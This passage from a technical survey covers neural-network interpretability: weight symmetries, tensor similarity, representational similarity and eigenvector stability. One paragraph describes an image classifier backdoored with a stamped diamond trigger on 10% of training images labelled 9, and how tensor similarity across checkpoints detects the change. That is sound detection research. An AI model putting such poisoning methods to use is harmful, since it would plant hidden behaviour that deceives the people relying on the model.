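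Their first experiment tested whether later layers can undo a transformation. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a random matrix, froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The next layer could compensate exactly for a matrix from the intertwiner group, but with probability 1, no change to the next weight matrix can compensate for a random rotation on all inputs. Over ten trials, rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than members of the intertwiner group did.

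The second experiment looked at meaning. A method called network dissection compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that people have labeled with concepts such as objects, textures and colors. It counts the unit as interpretable if the overlap is large enough (more than 4% of the combined area). Godfrey and colleagues measured the share of interpretable units while gradually rotating the activations of three image classifiers:

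| Network | Activation function on the measured output | Interpretable share under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | fell |
| ResNet-50, modified | none | did not fall |
| ConvNeXt | none | rose |

This fits the idea that the activation function makes the neurons' axes special, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covers only three networks, and the two without an activation function matched far fewer concepts to begin with.

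Symmetry also doesn't account for all the differences between training runs, since neurons from separate runs are not just reordered and rescaled copies of each other. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, allowing only a permutation and positive rescaling in between. This reduced accuracy by less than 10% at all but one layer, but an unrestricted linear map hardly reduced it at all.

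With one output, a rotation can replace all the squared neurons without changing the function, so the previous argument gives the wrong conclusion for squares. Their intertwiner group contains the permutations and all non-zero rescalings. Suppose this group maps a finite set of lines to itself, and take a diagonal matrix in the group with distinct positive entries. Some power of this matrix maps each line to itself, so each line must be an axis. The argument would then imply, incorrectly, that squared neurons are as safe to read as ReLU neurons.

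The argument fails because the intertwiner condition requires more than an unchanged function. The jump in the second derivative at each neuron's plane justifies reading squared-ReLU neurons. For quadratic networks with several outputs, the justification is the uniqueness of the decomposition.

The two experiments would also turn out differently for a network with quadratic activations, one output and all readouts fixed at 1. Rotating the weighted sums would not reduce accuracy, even without fine-tuning. If training starts from Gaussian weights of equal variance, every rotation of the trained neurons is equally likely, so on average the neurons can't be more interpretable than their rotated versions.

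### Comparing functions instead of neurons

If two networks' neurons can't be matched, their functions can still be compared. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do this for polynomial networks with a measure called tensor similarity. For two functions $f$ and $g$, it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb E\,[f(x)^\top g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\,|f(x)|^2\;\mathbb E\,|g(x)|^2}} ,$$

where the averages run over standard Gaussian inputs. No data are necessary, because the averages of polynomials have exact formulas. For two quadratic forms with matrices $Q$ and $Q'$, for example, the numerator is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(QQ')+\mathrm{tr}\,Q\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q'$.

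The tensor similarity is 1 exactly when the functions are equal up to a positive factor. For a single layer, reordering, rescaling, swaps, rotations and boosts therefore don't change it. Multiplying the whole output by a positive factor doesn't change it either, although that is not a weight symmetry. Settings A and B above have a tensor similarity of 1, while the cosine similarity of their weights, in the order listed, is 0.43.

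Symmetrizing a deep network over all the inputs at once would require the full tensor, which is too large to store. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead give a recursion that symmetrizes each layer separately, but it can fail to detect that two networks compute the same function. For example, it gives a similarity of only 0.41 for the two deep networks that both compute $\big((x_1^2+x_2^2)^2,(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2\big)$, because it treats $x_1^2\cdot x_2^2$ and $(x_1x_2)\cdot(x_1x_2)$ as different terms. Such pairs are rare, but a low score doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions.

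Their clearest test involves a backdoor. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on photographs of house numbers, then stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labeled those images as 9. The trigger worked on 96% of stamped images, while test accuracy on clean images was 81%. For several measures, they calculated how much more similar checkpoints were within the periods before and after the attack than across them:

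| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images show the change most clearly, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity can be calculated without the trigger and also identifies the affected class. However, the calculation uses checkpoints from before the attack and the date it began, which someone inspecting a single finished model would not have.

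In another experiment, the classifier was trained on a growing set of digits, from which the 9 was later removed and then restored. The tensor similarity for output 9 grouped the stage without 9s with the stages before the network had first seen one. When a bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113, its function kept changing after validation accuracy had jumped to 100%. For a two-layer attention-only language model, tensor similarity divided 101 checkpoints into distinct phases, whereas the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

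Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are better evidence that the method can detect a change than that it can identify which components caused it. The method also works only on polynomial networks, which excludes most current models.

### The same function with different hidden activations

Many studies in machine learning and neuroscience compare networks by their hidden activations. They take the inner product of the activations for every pair of test inputs and correlate this table with the same table for another network or a brain. Theiss and colleagues calculate how much such comparisons can vary while the network's function stays fixed.

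The symmetries in their catalog change hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling neurons' response patterns. In a ReLU network, extra neurons can cancel in the output and still contribute to the table of inner products. As the width grows, the range of possible correlations with a fixed reference therefore widens, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. With ten test inputs in general position (which requires at least nine input dimensions), 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or $-1$ for any reference.

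Squared neurons can show this effect without any spare neurons. For $3x_1^2+x_2^2$, the network whose neurons read one input each has these activations:

| Input | Unrotated network | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $(3,\,0)$ | $(1.5,\,1.5)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5)$ |

The two inputs have perpendicular activations in the unrotated network, but their activations point in the same direction in the rotated one. Both networks compute the same function, so the similarity of the activations is not evidence of how the network treats the two inputs.

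Theiss and colleagues also show when the ambiguity disappears. Among equivalent ReLU networks, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have no canceling neurons, if the width allows it. Each remaining plane then contributes to the table in proportion to its neurons' combined contribution to the function. Under an additional independence condition, the table is unique. In quadratic networks with one output and trained readouts, the smallest sum similarly removes the ambiguity by selecting the eigenvectors, if the eigenvalues are all different. Both conclusions apply to a trained network only if training reached the minimum.

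### A unique neuron can still be hard to interpret

Even when the network's function determines a neuron, the neuron may not represent a single concept. A neuron with read-in vector $(1,1)$ responds to both inputs, whether or not they are related.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much a neuron's weights reveal about what activates it. The main model is the size of GPT-2 small and uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that lacks the rotation symmetries of quadratic activations. From the weights, Oskin recovered the eight inputs that drive a neuron most strongly with 58.9% agreement, 37 times the chance level. For lower-ranked inputs, agreement fell below chance. Only a little over a quarter of what drives a neuron came from tokens that the embedding groups into a category, and the rest had no name in the vocabulary.

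Easily readable weights aren't a sign of a good model either. Three of Oskin's eight training runs failed to converge properly. These runs scored 41 to 49 on a related measure of how well weights predict a neuron's inputs, while the successful runs scored 34 to 38.

### Nearly equal eigenvalues

Reading the interaction matrix instead of the neurons avoids the rotation problem, but its eigenvectors can be unstable. Take two eigenvalues that differ by $\delta$ and add a small mixed term $\varepsilon$:

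$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda+\delta&\varepsilon\\ \varepsilon&\lambda\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors turn by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\tan2\theta=\frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

What matters is the size of the change relative to the gap between the eigenvalues. With $\varepsilon=0.005$, the function changes by only $0.01\,x_1x_2$:

| Eigenvalues before the change | Gap | Rotation of the eigenvectors |
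|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.14° |
| 2.1 and 2 | 0.1 | 2.9° |
| 2.01 and 2 | 0.01 | 22.5° |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 45° |

If two eigenvalues are close to each other but far from all others, the plane spanned by their eigenvectors is stable, so it is a better object to interpret than either vector. Near-ties also complicate comparisons between training runs. Pearce and colleagues compared eigenvectors in order of importance, but a tiny change can swap two nearly tied eigenvectors, so that the comparison pairs vectors that are almost perpendicular. The similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 they found for top eigenvectors may therefore understate how similar the functions were. Most eigenvalues in the models they studied were close to zero, so many of the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are probably too unstable to interpret.

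### Inputs that fill only part of the space

All the uniqueness results above assume that the function is known for every input. Zhao and colleagues also consider symmetries that preserve the function only on a subset of the data, and there can be many more of these.

If all inputs lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space, adding a vector perpendicular to that subspace to any read-in vector changes no output. This gives $d-m$ free directions per read-in vector, for any activation. Only the part of the read-in vector within the subspace can safely be read off the weights. Step 4 of the procedure can detect this freedom if it uses the outputs on the actual data instead of the coefficients.

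Removing the perpendicular parts may not be enough, because the width limit depends on $m$. A layer with 64 inputs, 256 squared neurons and 64 outputs is well within the limit if the inputs fill the whole space. If they fill only $m = 16$ dimensions, the parameter count allows at most 110 identifiable neurons. The layer exceeds that limit, so its neurons form continuous families even within the subspace.

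Inputs on a curved surface cause a different ambiguity. If a normalization layer gives every input length 1, then $x_1^2+x_2^2=1$ for two inputs, and

$$3x_1^2+x_2^2=1+2x_1^2=3-2x_2^2 .$$

With an output bias, the same function on these inputs can come from two positive neurons, one positive neuron or one negative neuron. So the function no longer determines even the number of neurons of each sign, which can normally be read off the weights. In any dimension, adding a multiple of the identity to the interaction matrix only changes the output by a constant, which the bias can offset. The function therefore determines the eigenvectors and the differences between eigenvalues, but not the eigenvalues themselves.

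Tensor similarity has a related weakness, because it averages over Gaussian inputs whatever the actual data look like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs on actual inputs. The correlation was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always $-10$. They attribute the lower correlation to weights that hardly affect the result, because the last number is almost never the answer. These inputs still determine every interaction matrix, since a constant input acts as a bias. But the Gaussian average treats the last number as varying around zero, so it gives the matrix entries a very different importance than they have on the data.
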